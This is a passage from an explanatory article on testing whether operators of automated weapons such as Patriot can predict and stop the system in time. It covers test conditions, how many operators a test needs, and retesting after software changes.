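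Ordinary trained operators should take the test, because the engineers who built the system already know the answers. Operators should be tested when they are tired and busy as well as when they are rested and unhurried. Examiners should also measure whether operators can stop the weapon in time, because an operator who predicts an attack perfectly still can't control the weapon if finding the right menu takes 40 seconds.

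The number of operators matters too. If the true share who would fail is p, the chance that n independent operators all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

Even if 30 operators all answer correctly, as many as about one in ten of all operators could still answer wrongly. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 operators with no failures. Asking 30 people ten questions each would not be enough, because someone who misunderstands the automatic mode will probably get several related questions wrong.

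Neither the 2023 directive nor the December draft sets a pass mark. The directive provides for more testing when a weapon's software changes after its initial operational tests, mainly to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features. That testing should include the operators, because an update that makes Patriot better at recognising missiles could pass every technical test and still change when it fires, making a crew's previously correct predictions wrong.
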